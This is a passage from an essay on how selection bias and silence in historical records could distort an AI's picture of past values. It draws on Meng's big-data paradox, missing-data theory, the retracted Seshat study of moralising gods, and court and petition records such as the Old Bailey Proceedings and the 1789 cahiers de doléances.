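Correlations can't be large when records are rare, which is partly why 0.05 sounds weak. Meng shows that if the population is evenly split and 1% of people leave records, the correlation can't exceed about 0.1, even if every writer approves. For the same split and recording rate, the table shows how often approvers and disapprovers would have to leave records to produce various correlations.

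| Approvers who leave a record | Disapprovers who leave a record | Approval in the corpus (true rate 50%) | Correlation | What the corpus is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 50% | 0 | Its full size |
| 1.05% | 0.95% | 52.5% | 0.005 | 400 people |
| 1.33% | 0.67% | 67% | 0.034 | 9 people |
| 1.5% | 0.5% | 75% | 0.05 | 4 people |
| 2% | 0% | 100% | 0.1 | 1 person |

A correlation of 0.05 therefore means that approvers are three times as likely as disapprovers to leave a record. That ratio is plausible for a question on which rich and poor took opposite sides. The correlation looks even more harmless in a sparser archive. If 0.15% of approvers and 0.05% of disapprovers left records, approval in the corpus would still be 75%, but the correlation would be only about 0.016.

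An AI that learns from text may also count words rather than people. Meng extends his identity to weighted averages by multiplying *R* by each person's weight, which here can be the number of words they left. Suppose everyone in an evenly split population left a record, but approvers wrote 300 words each and disapprovers wrote 100. Three-quarters of the words would come from approvers, producing the same 25-point error as before.

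The identity also applies separately to each stage of selection between a life and a machine-readable text. The errors from successive stages add up, or partly cancel if they point in opposite directions. The same correlation produces about ten times as much error at a stage that 1% of people pass as at a stage that half of them pass, because the middle factor is 9.95 at the first and 1 at the second. For most periods, who wrote anything down therefore matters more than which of the listed documents a library chose to scan.

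The amount missing also depends on the target population. For Davis's few admirable people, *f* is close to 1 and selection causes almost no error.

### Large archives and false confidence

An AI that treated the 100,000 writers as a random sample would put approval at 75%, with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points, although the true figure was 50%. Adding more writers selected in the same way would shrink the margin of error but leave the estimate 25 points too high. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

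Meng measured the correlation between supporting Donald Trump and reporting one's choice in a large survey from the 2016 US presidential election, where the vote count later gave the true answer. The correlation was about −0.005, so Trump's voters were very slightly less likely to report their choice. Meng guessed that all the polls in the last weeks of the campaign might together have reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. With that correlation, the combined polls would have been only about as accurate as a random sample of 400 voters, with a margin of error of about 5 points instead of the 0.06 points expected from a random sample of 2.3 million.

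Surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in 2021 provide another test, because they can be checked against official figures for how many American adults had received a first dose. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) made this comparison for three surveys. One recruited about 250,000 people a week through Facebook, and by mid-May it overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey of about 75,000 people per round was 14 points too high. A panel of about 1,000 people, recruited by post from a random sample of addresses, was about 4 points off. In April, the Facebook survey was only as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten adults. Two of the three other small or medium surveys that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the official figure, so a small sample doesn't guarantee accuracy.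 *No Free Delivery Service* (2024), a study of passively collected data, likewise concludes that adding data is a very inefficient way to correct faults in sampling.

A corpus that gets the level of approval wrong may still be useful for comparisons. *Big data, big problems* (2021), a reply to Bradley and colleagues, argues that the data defect correlation can't show whether a survey is suitable for following trends. It also argues that for a task such as allocating resources between places, a large survey can be worth thousands of responses a week or more. The vaccine data partly support this. In March, the Facebook survey's ranking of the states by vaccination barely agreed with the official one (rank correlation 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement). By May the correlation was 0.78, even though the survey's national estimate was much too high. But the survey got the trend wrong, because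 its error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May.

When an archive is used to compare two periods, the error in the measured change is the difference between the errors for each period. If the archive overstates approval of usury by 20 points in both 1750 and 1850, it still measures the change correctly. This may no longer hold if selection changes, and in the British newspaper archive the mix of papers shifted over the century. The error can also grow while selection stays the same. Bradley and colleagues point out that if people's willingness to answer a survey stays constant while vaccination comes to depend more on personal choice than on eligibility, the link between answering and being vaccinated can grow stronger. Similarly, if an opinion once shared across classes became held mainly by the educated, it would seem to spread through the written record even if the number of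 people who held it never changed.

### Why the missing answers are missing

The correlation can't be calculated from a corpus alone, because everyone in it has *R* = 1. Meng could calculate it only after the election. Anyone who draws conclusions about a whole population from part of it therefore has to assume something about why the rest is missing. According to *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (2018), researchers before 1976 commonly assumed that data were missing by pure chance. Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976) set out the conditions under which they could safely ignore the reasons, and statisticians now distinguish three cases. The archival examples here are invented.

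*Missing completely at random* means that the chance of being missing is unrelated to the data. *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*, a chapter of an online textbook, describes it as every case having the same chance of being missing. Suppose a town clerk filed letters in the order they arrived, and damp later ruined every tenth box. The surviving letters would be a smaller but fair sample of the letters he filed. The term came after Rubin's paper. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) explains that Rubin combined two separate conditions to get the same result.

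*Missing at random* is a confusing name for a weaker condition. The chance that an answer is missing may depend on things researchers can still observe, but once they account for those things, it must not depend on the answer itself. Suppose a flood destroyed most letters from the riverside parishes, but a surviving tax roll lists everyone's parish. The letters are missing at random if, within each parish, the flood was equally likely to destroy approving and disapproving letters. Few riverside views survive, but researchers can compensate by giving those more weight.

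Data are *missing not at random* when their absence depends on the missing values themselves, even after accounting for everything observed. Suppose people burned letters that criticised the Church when they heard that an inquiry was coming. Two neighbours with the same trade and income but different views of the Church would then have different chances of leaving a record, so knowing everyone's parish and trade wouldn't be enough to correct for the missing letters.

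Strength of feeling can have a similar effect even without danger or censorship. Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) study ratings and feedback from users of online platforms, starting from the fact that people with stronger opinions are more likely to respond. If keen supporters and fierce opponents of a practice both write about it more than their indifferent neighbours, the records may show roughly the right average opinion but overstate how strongly people felt. An AI following Davis's instruction, which refers to what people "seriously disapproved of", might then conclude that many more people took a matter seriously than did.

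A 1936 American poll shows how much this kind of absence can matter. Before that year's presidential election, the magazine *Literary Digest* posted ballots to ten million people. The final count, reproduced by the teaching site History Matters, was 1,293,669 for Alfred Landon and 972,897 for Franklin Roosevelt, which gave Roosevelt 43% of the two-candidate vote. Roosevelt won the election with 60.8% of all votes, according to Random Services' *The Literary Digest Poll*, and about 62% of the two-candidate vote. By Meng's formula, the magazine's 2.3 million ballots gave an estimate about as accurate as a random sample of six voters would.

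The usual explanation for the Literary Digest's wrong forecast of the 1936 election is that the magazine took its addresses from telephone directories and car registrations, which favoured the well-off. Dominic Lusinchi (2012), in *"President" Landon and the 1936 Literary Digest Poll*, attributes the error largely to Roosevelt supporters who received ballots but didn't return them. Better address lists wouldn't have solved that problem, just as better scanning can't recover a letter that its writer chose not to send.

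### What the records establish by themselves

Researchers can avoid making any assumptions about the missing people if they accept a less precise answer. In *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* (2003), the economist Charles Manski works out what the data alone imply when the missing answers could be anything logically possible.

Suppose 40% of a population left records and 70% of those people approved of a practice. Recorded approvers then make up 0.4 × 0.7 = 28% of the population. True approval could be anywhere from 28%, if none of the other 60% approved, to 28% + 60% = 88%, if all of them did. The records can't narrow this range, which is always as wide as the share of the population that left no records. Horowitz and Manski (1995) make the same point about surveys in which some people don't answer. Researchers can still calculate bounds, but an exact estimate requires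 an untestable assumption.

For most historical populations, the bounds rule out very little. If 1% left records and 75% of them approved, true approval lies between 0.75% and 99.75%. Davis's rule depends on what people *mostly* disapproved of, and the bounds can establish a majority only if recorded disapprovers alone make up more than half the population. This requires more than half the population to have left records. If 40% did, even complete agreement among them shows only that between 40% and 100% of people felt that way.

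Modest assumptions can narrow the range. In the 40% example, suppose historians are confident that between 30% and 80% of the silent people approved. The lower limit becomes 28% + 0.6 × 30% = 46%, and the upper limit 28% + 0.6 × 80% = 76%. Chen and colleagues have developed methods that calculate the tightest range the data and assumptions allow. But a conclusion becomes less believable as the assumptions behind it become stronger, which Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility. An AI that kept to ranges would at least be able to distinguish conclusions about the past that came from the records from those that came from its designers' assumptions about the silent people.

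### Reweighting and overlap

Reweighting gives a single figure instead of a range. A researcher divides the population into groups, such as occupations, and finds each group's share from a census or tax roll. The researcher then averages the approval rates among each group's recorded members, weighting each rate by the group's share of the population. If clerks are 90% of the writers but 10% of the population, reweighting cuts their weight in the average from 90% to 10%.

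The method needs *overlap*, which means that every group in the target population has some chance of appearing in the records. If no labourer left a record, weighting cannot supply the missing approval rate for labourers. Overlap can also depend on who has the means to answer. The small vaccine survey gave tablets and internet access to panel members who had none at home. In one round, these members made up 21 people, or about 1% of the sample. When Bradley and colleagues dropped them, the estimate rose by half a point and moved further from the official figure. The Facebook survey had no such group to drop, because only people with an active Facebook account could join.

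Besides overlap, the recorded members of each group must resemble the unrecorded members on the question being studied, which is the missing-at-random assumption again. The following invented example has overlap but violates this assumption.

A hypothetical population of 100,000 has 10,000 clerks and 90,000 labourers. Of the clerks, 8,100 leave records, and 80% of clerks approve of a certain practice whether or not they leave records. Of the labourers, 900 (1%) leave records, and 30% of those approve of the practice, compared with 60% of the 89,100 who leave none. The labourers who leave records may approve less often because they learned to write in a chapel that preached against the practice.

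- The raw records contain 9,000 people, of whom 90% are clerks. Approval is 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%.
- Reweighting gives clerks 10% of the influence and labourers 90%. Approval is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%.
- True approval is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × (0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 60%), or about 62%.

The raw figure is 13 points too high and the reweighted figure is 27 points too low, so reweighting roughly doubled the error and turned a majority in favour into a majority against. The raw figure was closer only by luck, because the records had too many approving clerks and too many disapproving labourers, and these errors partly cancelled. The weights corrected the excess of clerks but not the excess of disapproval among the labourers who wrote, each of whom now represents 100 labourers.

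Weighting also makes estimates less precise, even when it works. Each labourer in the example counts 81 times as much as each clerk, so a few eccentric labourers could shift the result. The usual formula for this loss of precision reduces the 9,000 writers to an effective sample of about 1,100. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026), a review of such methods, notes that this formula leaves out any selection bias that remains after weighting. By Meng's measure, the raw corpus is equivalent to a random sample of about 13 people, and the reweighted corpus to one of about three.

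Nothing in the 9,000 records reveals the mistake. They would be exactly the same whatever the silent labourers thought:

| Silent labourers who approve | True approval in the population | Raw figure (75%) | Reweighted figure (35%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17% | 58 points too high | 18 points too high |
| 30% | 35% | 40 points too high | Correct |
| 60% | 62% | 13 points too high | 27 points too low |
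| 75% | 75% | Correct | 40 points too low |

Manski calls the missing-at-random assumption non-refutable for this reason. The National Academies make the same point about medical research in *The Prevention and Treatment of Missing Data in Clinical Trials* (2010). They warn that conclusions from incomplete data rest on subjective, untestable assumptions, and that users of common methods are not always aware of these assumptions.

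Reweighting can reduce the bias in real surveys, but it can still leave large errors. Runestone Academy, a publisher of online textbooks, has students reweight the *Literary Digest* poll by how people said they had voted in 1932. Roosevelt's share rises from 42.9% to 49.7%, still far below his actual 62%. When the students do this state by state, ten states switch to Roosevelt and he wins the election with 276 electoral votes. Lohr and Brick (2017), in *Roosevelt Predicted to Win*, also found that weighting by past votes picks the right winner but leaves a very large bias. The calculation assumes that 1932 Roosevelt voters who returned their ballots were as loyal to him as those who didn't. The Census Bureau weighted its vaccine survey by education and race, but in late May the survey still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points. Bradley and colleagues suspect that political allegiance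 was part of the reason, but the Bureau isn't allowed to ask about it and so couldn't weight by it.

Researchers working with archives can usually weight only by characteristics that interested a tax collector or registrar, such as sex, parish, trade and property. Reweighting by these is sensible when they account for most of the link between whether people wrote and whether they held the value being studied, but risky when the few people from a poor group who wrote had an unusual reason to do so, as they often did.

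### Outside evidence for the weights

To justify reweighting, a researcher needs evidence about the people who didn't write. The best kind is a count that covers everybody, like the official vaccination figures. Suppose every adult in the example town once voted on the practice, and a surviving record shows that 62% approved. The researcher would know that the reweighted estimate of 35% was wrong, and could calculate that about 60% of the labourers who didn't write must have approved.

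Bradley and colleagues note that one clear mismatch in such a check shows that a sample is unrepresentative, but agreement on one question doesn't show that it is representative on others. The town's letters might match the vote on lending at interest and still be badly wrong about the treatment of servants. Behaviour can also be a poor guide to values. A count of families who paid for church pews may include some who did so to please an employer.

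A small record can also help if the people in it were chosen at random rather than choosing to take part. Suppose an official questioned 25 labourers chosen by lot. The approval rate among them would typically be wrong by about 10 points, compared with 30 points for the 900 labourers who chose to write. Where both sources exist, the researcher should give the 25 far more weight than their number alone would justify. However, the official would have written down their answers and might have misreported them.

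Experience with similar records offers weaker support. Meng suggests using the correlations measured after one election to judge the polls before the next, since these correlations reflect habits of answering that may last. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) found such a bias again in a poll for the 2024 presidential election, although the pollsters had matched their sample to the population. A historian could likewise measure how far letters misrepresented one town where a full count survives, and allow for a similar error in neighbouring towns. This works only if people in all these towns had similar reasons for writing or keeping quiet.

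Finally, something may have made some people more likely to leave records without affecting what they valued. Economists call this an instrumental variable. Suppose a benefactor had founded free schools in parishes chosen by lot. Half the labourers in those parishes left records, and 64% of that half approved of the practice, so Manski's bounds on approval among all labourers there are 32% and 82%. If schooling didn't change their opinion, labourers in the other parishes should have approved at about the same rate, so the 30% approval among the few who left records in those other parishes can't represent all the labourers there.

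The assumption that labourers in two sets of parishes had the same approval rate can sometimes be proved false, unlike the assumption that records are missing at random. It is false if the bounds from the two sets don't overlap. But overlapping bounds don't prove it true, and the historian would still have to show that the schools taught labourers to write without also teaching them what to approve of.

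## What silence in the record can show

Every correction for missing people relies on answers that somebody recorded, and on many questions nobody recorded any. If no letter, sermon or court case from a district mentions an objection to lending at interest, a historian may conclude that nobody there objected. Inferring that something was absent because no record mentions it is called an *argument from silence*.

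Some arguments from silence are good. If a cook's account book lists every purchase for a year but never mentions sugar, the household probably bought none. The same silence in a bundle of love letters is almost no evidence, because lovers seldom write about groceries.

### How much silence is worth

Silence counts against a belief only so far as the belief, if held, would probably have been recorded. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence, turns this into numbers. Let *p* be the probability that a community held the belief, judged before anyone looks at its records. Let *q* be the chance that a community holding the belief left a trace that survives. If communities without the belief never leave a false trace of it, then

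P(held, given silence) = *p*(1 − *q*) / (*p*(1 − *q*) + 1 − *p*)

If 100 of 200 communities held a belief, a community picked at random has a 50% chance of having held it. Suppose 5% of the believing communities left a trace of it. The other 95 are then silent, along with the 100 that never held the belief. A silent community has a 95 in 195 chance of having held it, or about 49%, so we learn almost nothing from its silence. If 90% left a trace, only 10 of the 110 silent communities held the belief, and the probability falls to about 9%.

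| Chance that the belief, if held, left a trace | Probability after silence, starting from 50% | Probability after silence, starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49% | 90% |
| 50% | 33% | 82% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |
| 99% | 1% | 8% |

The last column applies when a belief was common among a community's neighbours. Even if nine in ten communities that held the belief left a trace of it, a community that left none still has a nearly even chance of having held it.

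Several silent records are stronger evidence that a belief was absent than one is, provided they are independent. If people held the belief and each of ten letters had a 5% chance of mentioning it, there was a 40% chance that at least one would. If none does, an even chance that people held the belief falls to about 37%. If one cautious clerk wrote all ten letters, their silence may be little more informative than that of a single letter.

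What silence shows also depends on whether anyone described the community at all. A careful observer who wrote three hundred pages on a people's religion would probably have mentioned a god who punished thieves, so the omission is evidence that they didn't believe in one. If nobody wrote about their religion, and observers were no more likely to reach communities with such a god than communities without one, the lack of a record gives no reason to raise or lower an initial estimate, such as a 50% chance that they believed in one.

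### Gods who punish wrongdoing

A dispute over the history of religion shows what happens when researchers treat both kinds of blank as absence. According to the "big gods" hypothesis, belief in gods who punish people for wronging one another helped strangers cooperate, and so helped societies grow large. *Complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a databank called Seshat. Research assistants, advised by historians and archaeologists, build Seshat by turning scholarship about past societies into standard entries.

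The researchers chose 30 regions around the world and recorded which political unit occupied each one at 100-year intervals, going back up to 10,000 years. Each observation covers one region at one date, such as Upper Egypt in 1500 BC. They combined 51 measures, including population, territory and levels of government, into a complexity score from 0 to 1. They counted "moralising gods" as present if people believed in a creator or ruler of the cosmos who enforced human morality. They also counted belief in supernatural punishment for breaches of fairness, reciprocity or group loyalty, even without a god, as with karma.

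If belief in moralising gods helped societies to grow, complexity should have risen faster after the belief appeared. In the 12 regions with complexity data from both periods, it rose more than five times as fast before the belief appeared as after. In ten of the 12, moralising gods appeared within a century of the complexity score passing 0.6, which corresponds to roughly a million people. Whitehouse and colleagues concluded that moralising gods followed the rise of complex societies and did not cause it.

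Beheim, Atkinson and colleagues re-examined an earlier study's data and code in *Treatment of missing data determined conclusions regarding moralizing gods* (2021). Of the 801 observations in the earlier study's statistical tests, 490 (61%) were originally recorded as "unknown". The analysis treated all of them as absences, which the earlier paper didn't mention. Only 12 observations were known absences.

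In one test, a line of code replaced every missing value with a zero. The before-and-after comparison also treated missing data as absence, but less visibly. The program selected the centuries in which moralising gods were known to be present, using a command that treats missing values as "false" by default. It then counted all earlier centuries as the time before moralising gods, including those for which nobody had any information.

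In a supplement, Beheim and colleagues work out that if no unknown case had a belief in moralising gods, then every community that ever held this belief must have left evidence that survived and reached the databank, so *q* has to be 100%. That is very hard to defend for a South American people without writing.

### What writing does to the dates

The assumption affects the order of events because beliefs and complexity leave different traces. Archaeologists can judge a society's size and organisation from its buildings and coins, but they rarely find physical evidence of what people believed the gods punish. Such a belief is usually recorded only after people acquire writing and describe their gods, or a literate visitor describes them. That step, and each later step before the belief enters the databank, can make the first recorded date later than the true one. Beheim and colleagues call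 this error forward bias.

Suppose a people came to believe in moralising gods in 1000 BC, grew rapidly from 900 to 600 BC, and began to write about religion in 600 BC. The databank would show the belief appearing after the growth, although the belief came first.

Whitehouse and colleagues had considered this, and pointed out that writing came before the first evidence of moralising gods in nine of the 12 regions, by an average of 400 years. This helps their case somewhat, because silence is better evidence that a belief was absent when people could write. But it depends on what they wrote, since 400 years of tax lists could leave out moralising gods even if people believed in them. The argument also bears only indirectly on the centuries before writing, where most of the unknowns are. Beheim and colleagues found information about moralising gods in only eight of the 390 observations with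 a complexity score below 0.4.

Hawai'i is an example of the problem. In the 2019 data, moralising gods first appear there when Europeans arrive and write about them, but comparisons with other Polynesian peoples suggest that Hawaiians believed in such gods long before then.

### How much the result depended on the blanks

Beheim and colleagues reran the before-and-after comparison with the gods' first appearance dated slightly earlier, using the seven centuries on either side of that date. They also ran it without the six regions where conquerors or missionaries had brought the beliefs.

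| Regions | Date of first appearance | When complexity rose faster |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 | As recorded | Before moralising gods |
| All 12 | One century earlier | After moralising gods |
| Six without conquest or mission | As recorded | No clear difference |
| Six without conquest or mission | One century earlier | No clear difference |
| Six without conquest or mission | Three centuries earlier | After moralising gods |

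A single century could reverse the result partly because of how Seshat handled conquest. For one century, the Deccan, in India, takes on the figures of the empire that ruled it. Its recorded population rises from 20,000 to 18 million and its complexity score from 0.31 to 0.88, and both return to their earlier values the next century. The empire also brought the first recorded moralising gods, so the program counted the rise as growth before the gods and the fall as decline after them.

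Patrick Savage, one of the original authors, replied in *Additional robustness analyses confirm that complex societies precede moralizing gods throughout world history*, on Springer Nature Communities. He objected that moving the date makes no sense where there is a historical record of when a belief arrived. It would put Zoroastrianism in what is now Pakistan a century before the Persian empire that brought it. This is a good objection to the reversal across all 12 regions, although the arrival of Zoroastrianism doesn't show that local people didn't already have punishing gods.

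For the other six regions, Savage calculated how late the first records would have to be to reverse the pattern. A lag of 100 years reversed none of them, 200 years reversed one, 300 years two, and 500 years three. He called 500 years an extremely large margin of error. But Beheim and colleagues used statistical models to estimate an average lag of about 950 years.

That estimate has its own weakness. Subtracting the 490 unknowns and 12 absences from 801 leaves 299 known presences, so 96% of the known observations are presences. One would expect this if scholars could record a belief from one passage but needed a fairly full account of a religion to record its absence. The data would then be missing not at random, and models fitted to the known cases would overestimate how common moralising gods were in the unknown ones. The models were also fitted to only eight observations at the low end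 of the complexity scale. Without any assumption about the unknowns, we can conclude only that moralising gods were present in between 37% and 99% of the observations. The critique therefore shows that the 2019 data can't support the 2019 conclusion, but it doesn't establish that the gods came first.

Anthropologists' accounts of societies without writing provide some outside evidence. Beheim and colleagues cite a survey of 74 Austronesian societies with simple political organisation, of which 27, or 36%, had moralising gods. Coding every small society as having no such gods is therefore clearly wrong, though most of the 74 had none. The survey treated silence as absence only where a detailed account of a society's religion existed.

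Even a detailed account doesn't help if the coder overlooks what it contains. Seshat marked the Orokaiva of Papua New Guinea as having no moralising gods at any time. Yet one of its sources describes demigods who, in Orokaiva belief, founded the institutions that embody the people's moral rules.

### The retraction and the second attempt

Whitehouse and colleagues retracted the paper in July 2021. In the notice, which Retraction Watch (2021) reproduced, they accepted that they should have labelled the gods "absent" or "inferred absent" in the data, instead of turning unknowns into zeros during the analysis. They did not concede that the gods might have been present. They said better data still strongly supported their conclusions, but the changes were large enough to require a retraction. Bret Beheim told Retraction Watch that he had objected less to the conclusion than to the lack of openness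 about how much data was missing.

The corrected study, *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* (Whitehouse, François and colleagues, 2021), used more data and tested cause and effect more directly. It again found that the largest rises in complexity came before moralising gods. *Big Gods and big science* (Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2022), a reply to commentators, attributes both complexity and moralising religion mainly to warfare and productive farming.

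For the new data, the team consulted specialists and published written reasons for each judgement. Seshat's *Moralizing Supernatural Punishment and Reward Reviewed Data Tables* give the reasons for Latium, the region around Rome. The researchers infer from the earliest Roman laws, later Roman writing and neighbouring cultures that the gods there were not mainly concerned with how people treated one another from 3600 to 510 BC. They infer that people did expect the gods to punish oath-breakers, because similar oath formulas occur across the Indo-European languages. They list as "unknown" whether people expected punishment after death.

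These arguments draw on later and neighbouring peoples and rely little on silence, and a critic can challenge them one at a time. They are much better than a blanket zero. But the first inference assumes that religion in Latium stayed much the same for over 3,000 years. If analysts then count each century separately, they turn one judgement into about 31 observations.

The new coding is also closer to the critics' position. It records supernatural punishment for wrongdoing in Hawai'i from AD 1000, long before Europeans arrived. Turchin and colleagues report that their experts reached a judgement on 27 religions that had grown up within a single culture without a founding revelation. The experts found no such punishment in nine, a limited amount in 16 and a high level in two. Turchin and colleagues say this doesn't change their conclusion, because punishing a few offences is different from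 making morality the main concern of religion. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much a god must care about morality to count as "big".

Purzycki, Bendixen and Lightner (2023) argue in *Coding, causality, and statistical craft* that the question is unresolved. Turchin and colleagues quote their complaint that Seshat has replaced most of its missing values with "inferred absences" that have no basis in the evidence, and answer that these critics had not consulted the hundreds of pages of reasons for those inferences. The two sides also disagree about whether the new statistical method can identify causes at all. It remains open how far an expert's inference about people who left no texts should count as data.

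### Three meanings of silence

Anyone learning values from a fixed corpus faces the same problem, with far more blanks. An AI that measures a value by how often people mention it scores every unmentioned value as zero, much as the 2019 code did. But a value may be missing from the records for three different reasons.

**Nobody held it.** This is what the zero assumes, and sometimes it is right.

A value may be missing from the record because it was too obvious to state. People write about what they disagree on, and few letters explain that it is wrong to poison a neighbour's well because few correspondents needed to be told. Often nobody asked about such values, either. Purzycki and his collaborators found that people who were asked directly about their local gods tended to say the gods cared about punishing theft, murder and deceit. The Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, attributed an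 interest in morality to two deities. Researchers working from a fixed corpus cannot ask the people in it such questions.

**A view may be missing from the record because its holders could not write it down or dared not.** Most labouring people in early modern England couldn't write down an opinion. In 1697 the authorities in Edinburgh hanged a student, Thomas Aikenhead, for blasphemy, which gave anyone in the city who shared his doubts a strong reason not to write them down.

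Silence does little to separate these explanations, as the following invented numbers show. Suppose four accounts of a value are equally likely before anyone opens the archive.

| What was true of the value | Chance that the records never mention it | Probability after finding no mention |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody held it | 95% | 33% |
| Everyone took it for granted | 90% | 31% |
| Only people who couldn't or dared not write held it | 97% | 33% |
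| People who wrote disagreed about it openly | 10% | 3% |

The silence nearly rules out an open quarrel among people who wrote. It leaves the other three accounts about equally likely, although they have opposite implications for an AI. The value might deserve no weight, or it might be the one thing everyone agreed on.

To tell them apart, a researcher has to find records in which the value would have come up, so that *q* is high. Values that people take for granted tend to appear when somebody violates them, in court cases, insults and accounts of scandals. If detailed descriptions show people doing in public what the value would forbid, and nobody minding, that society probably didn't hold the value. The opinions of people who didn't write sometimes appear in the complaints of those who did. The Roman poet Lucretius wrote in the first century BC that people feared endless punishment after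 death. Educated Romans scorned such fears, which Seshat's researchers take as a sign that ordinary people had them.

The distinction matters for Davis's rule because biographers record the objections that made their subject unusual, such as a campaign against duelling, and seldom mention that he also opposed massacre. An AI that mistook this silence for indifference would learn his opposition to duelling but miss the more basic prohibition on massacre.

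Reading silence as hidden dissent can also be a mistake, because fear can explain the absence of any opinion, including opinions that nobody held until long afterwards. Designers who wanted the people of 1700 to agree with them could attribute their own views to the silent majority, and nothing in the archive would contradict them. A claim that people secretly objected to something therefore needs separate evidence, such as a law against voicing the objection, a prosecution, or a few people who voiced it anyway.

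## People whose words were recorded by others

Researchers can study the values of people without writing through what clerks, officials, interviewers and folklore collectors wrote down about them. Historians have recovered such people's opinions this way for decades, and their work is the strongest reply to the charge that an archive represents only the literate and the rich. A *mediated record* is a record of a person's words or acts made by someone else, and it may be the only place where a labouring woman's views survive.

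Words recorded by others can mislead in two ways. The first is ordinary selection bias. A court, for example, hears mostly from people caught up in crimes. The second is distortion by the recorder, who may ask leading questions, frighten people into flattery, translate badly or leave out what seems unimportant. Suppose a landlord's bailiff questions all 100 tenants of an estate. Sixty resent the rent, but only 15 dare to tell him. His notes cover every tenant but understate resentment by 45 percentage points. Reweighting could not correct this, because the answers are wrong.

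### Words spoken in court

The Roman Inquisition, the Catholic Church's tribunal against heresy, tried Domenico Scandella, a miller from Friuli in north-eastern Italy, in 1584 and again in 1599. His neighbours called him Menocchio. The historian Carlo Ginzburg told his story in *The Cheese and the Worms* (1976), named after Menocchio's account of creation, in which the world formed out of chaos as cheese forms out of milk, and the angels appeared in it like worms. Menocchio could read and write, but hardly any trace of his opinions would survive if nobody had denounced him and no notary had written down his answers.

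Some of those opinions were about how people should live. Menocchio thought loving one's neighbour was more important than loving God. He also thought that blasphemy was no sin because it hurt nobody else, and that using Latin in lawsuits betrayed the poor, who couldn't follow what was happening to them. At his second trial he retold a story about a father who leaves his sons three rings that look alike. He used it to argue that Christians, Jews and Muslims each believe they have the true faith and nobody can tell who is right. The authorities executed him soon afterwards. A reader of the sermons and treatises of the time would have little reason to expect a village miller to support religious toleration.

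The notary wrote down the questions as well as the answers, so Ginzburg could see what the judges had prompted. He gave most weight to answers that they hadn't suggested and didn't understand, such as Menocchio's claim that the world formed the way cheese forms from milk. Ginzburg had used the same method in *The Night Battles* (1966), about villagers in Friuli called benandanti, who said their spirits went out at night to fight witches for the harvest. The first inquisitors to hear this were baffled. Their successors spent decades pressing benandanti to admit that they were witches themselves, and eventually some did. Someone who read only the late trials would mistake the inquisitors' beliefs for the villagers'.

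Historians disagree about how much Menocchio's case reveals about other villagers. Ginzburg argued that his odd interpretations of the books he read drew on an old oral culture shared by peasants. Critics replied that he could have got many of his ideas from educated people, and that one argumentative miller is a poor guide to his neighbours. An inquisition also looks for dissenters, so its files contain far more heresy than the villages did. Letters written under threat of prosecution have the opposite bias.

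Ordinary criminal courts heard from a much wider range of people. From 1674 to 1913, publishers issued the *Proceedings*, accounts of trials at the Old Bailey, London's main criminal court. According to HRI Digital's description of the project that put them online, the *Proceedings* cover some 197,000 trials in 127 million words and are the largest source on non-elite lives ever published. Servants, sailors and street sellers appear in them as victims, witnesses and defendants.

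The *Proceedings* are selective reports of trials, although they look like transcripts. According to Digital Panopticon's *Old Bailey Proceedings*, a guide to the source, the reporters were almost always accurate in what they printed but left out a great deal to save space. They often cut defendants' testimony severely, and from the late eighteenth century they printed very little about trials for rape and sodomy. By then, London Lives' *Old Bailey Proceedings* explains, the readership had narrowed to lawyers and public officials. Defendants had the strongest reason to explain why an act was not wrong, but their words were among the most likely to be left out. Even the words printed as direct speech need checking. *The Old Bailey Proceedings, 1674-1834*, which describes how linguists turned this speech into a searchable collection, assesses its reliability before using it.

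Historians have still learned about values from these trials. In *The London Hanged* (1991), Peter Linebaugh used them to argue that many workers regarded the scraps and spillage of their trades as part of their wages, such as the offcuts of wood that shipwrights took home. Employers increasingly prosecuted such taking as theft, and in their own letters they would describe it only as dishonesty. But a defendant who could be hanged had a strong reason to claim that custom allowed what he did.

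Remarks witnesses made in passing are safer evidence, because a witness to a burglary had no reason to lie about whether he was at work, and the reporter had no reason to alter what he said. The economic historian Hans-Joachim Voth used what witnesses mentioned doing at the time of a crime to reconstruct Londoners' working hours. He found that Monday was commonly a day off around 1750 but had largely become a working day by 1800. But the change could mean that people had come to want money more than leisure, or that they could no longer afford the leisure.

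### Grievances addressed to the king

In 1789 Louis XVI of France, nearly bankrupt, summoned the Estates General, an assembly of the clergy, the nobility and the commoners. His government told communities across the country to elect delegates and send them with lists of complaints and requests, the *cahiers de doléances*. About 40,000 rural communities drew one up, most within a few weeks. Unlike a court, this procedure did not pick out troublemakers. Shapiro and Markoff (2001), in *Officially Solicited Petitions*, think almost every village took part.

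The French cahiers de doléances of 1789, or lists of grievances, recorded only some people's opinions, and not always in their own words. Village assemblies were open to men aged 25 or over who were on the tax roll. Nunneries and noblewomen who held fiefs could send male delegates, but the rules excluded nearly all other women. Protestants had no assemblies of their own. Many villages borrowed phrases from model cahiers that political campaigners circulated, and some relied on a priest or lawyer to write theirs.

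Shapiro and Markoff coded 748 cahiers from rural parishes, 166 from the nobility and 198 from the Third Estate's higher assemblies, which townsmen tended to dominate. They split each cahier into separate grievances, about 100,000 in all, and gave each grievance one code for its subject and another for the action the assembly wanted. A demand to abolish the salt tax, for instance, has the salt tax as its subject and abolition as its action. Further codes show whether the demand was conditional or applied only locally. The scheme has 1,227 subjects and 91 standard actions. Because subjects and actions are coded separately, researchers can count how often villagers mentioned the salt tax and, separately, how often they asked for something to be abolished.

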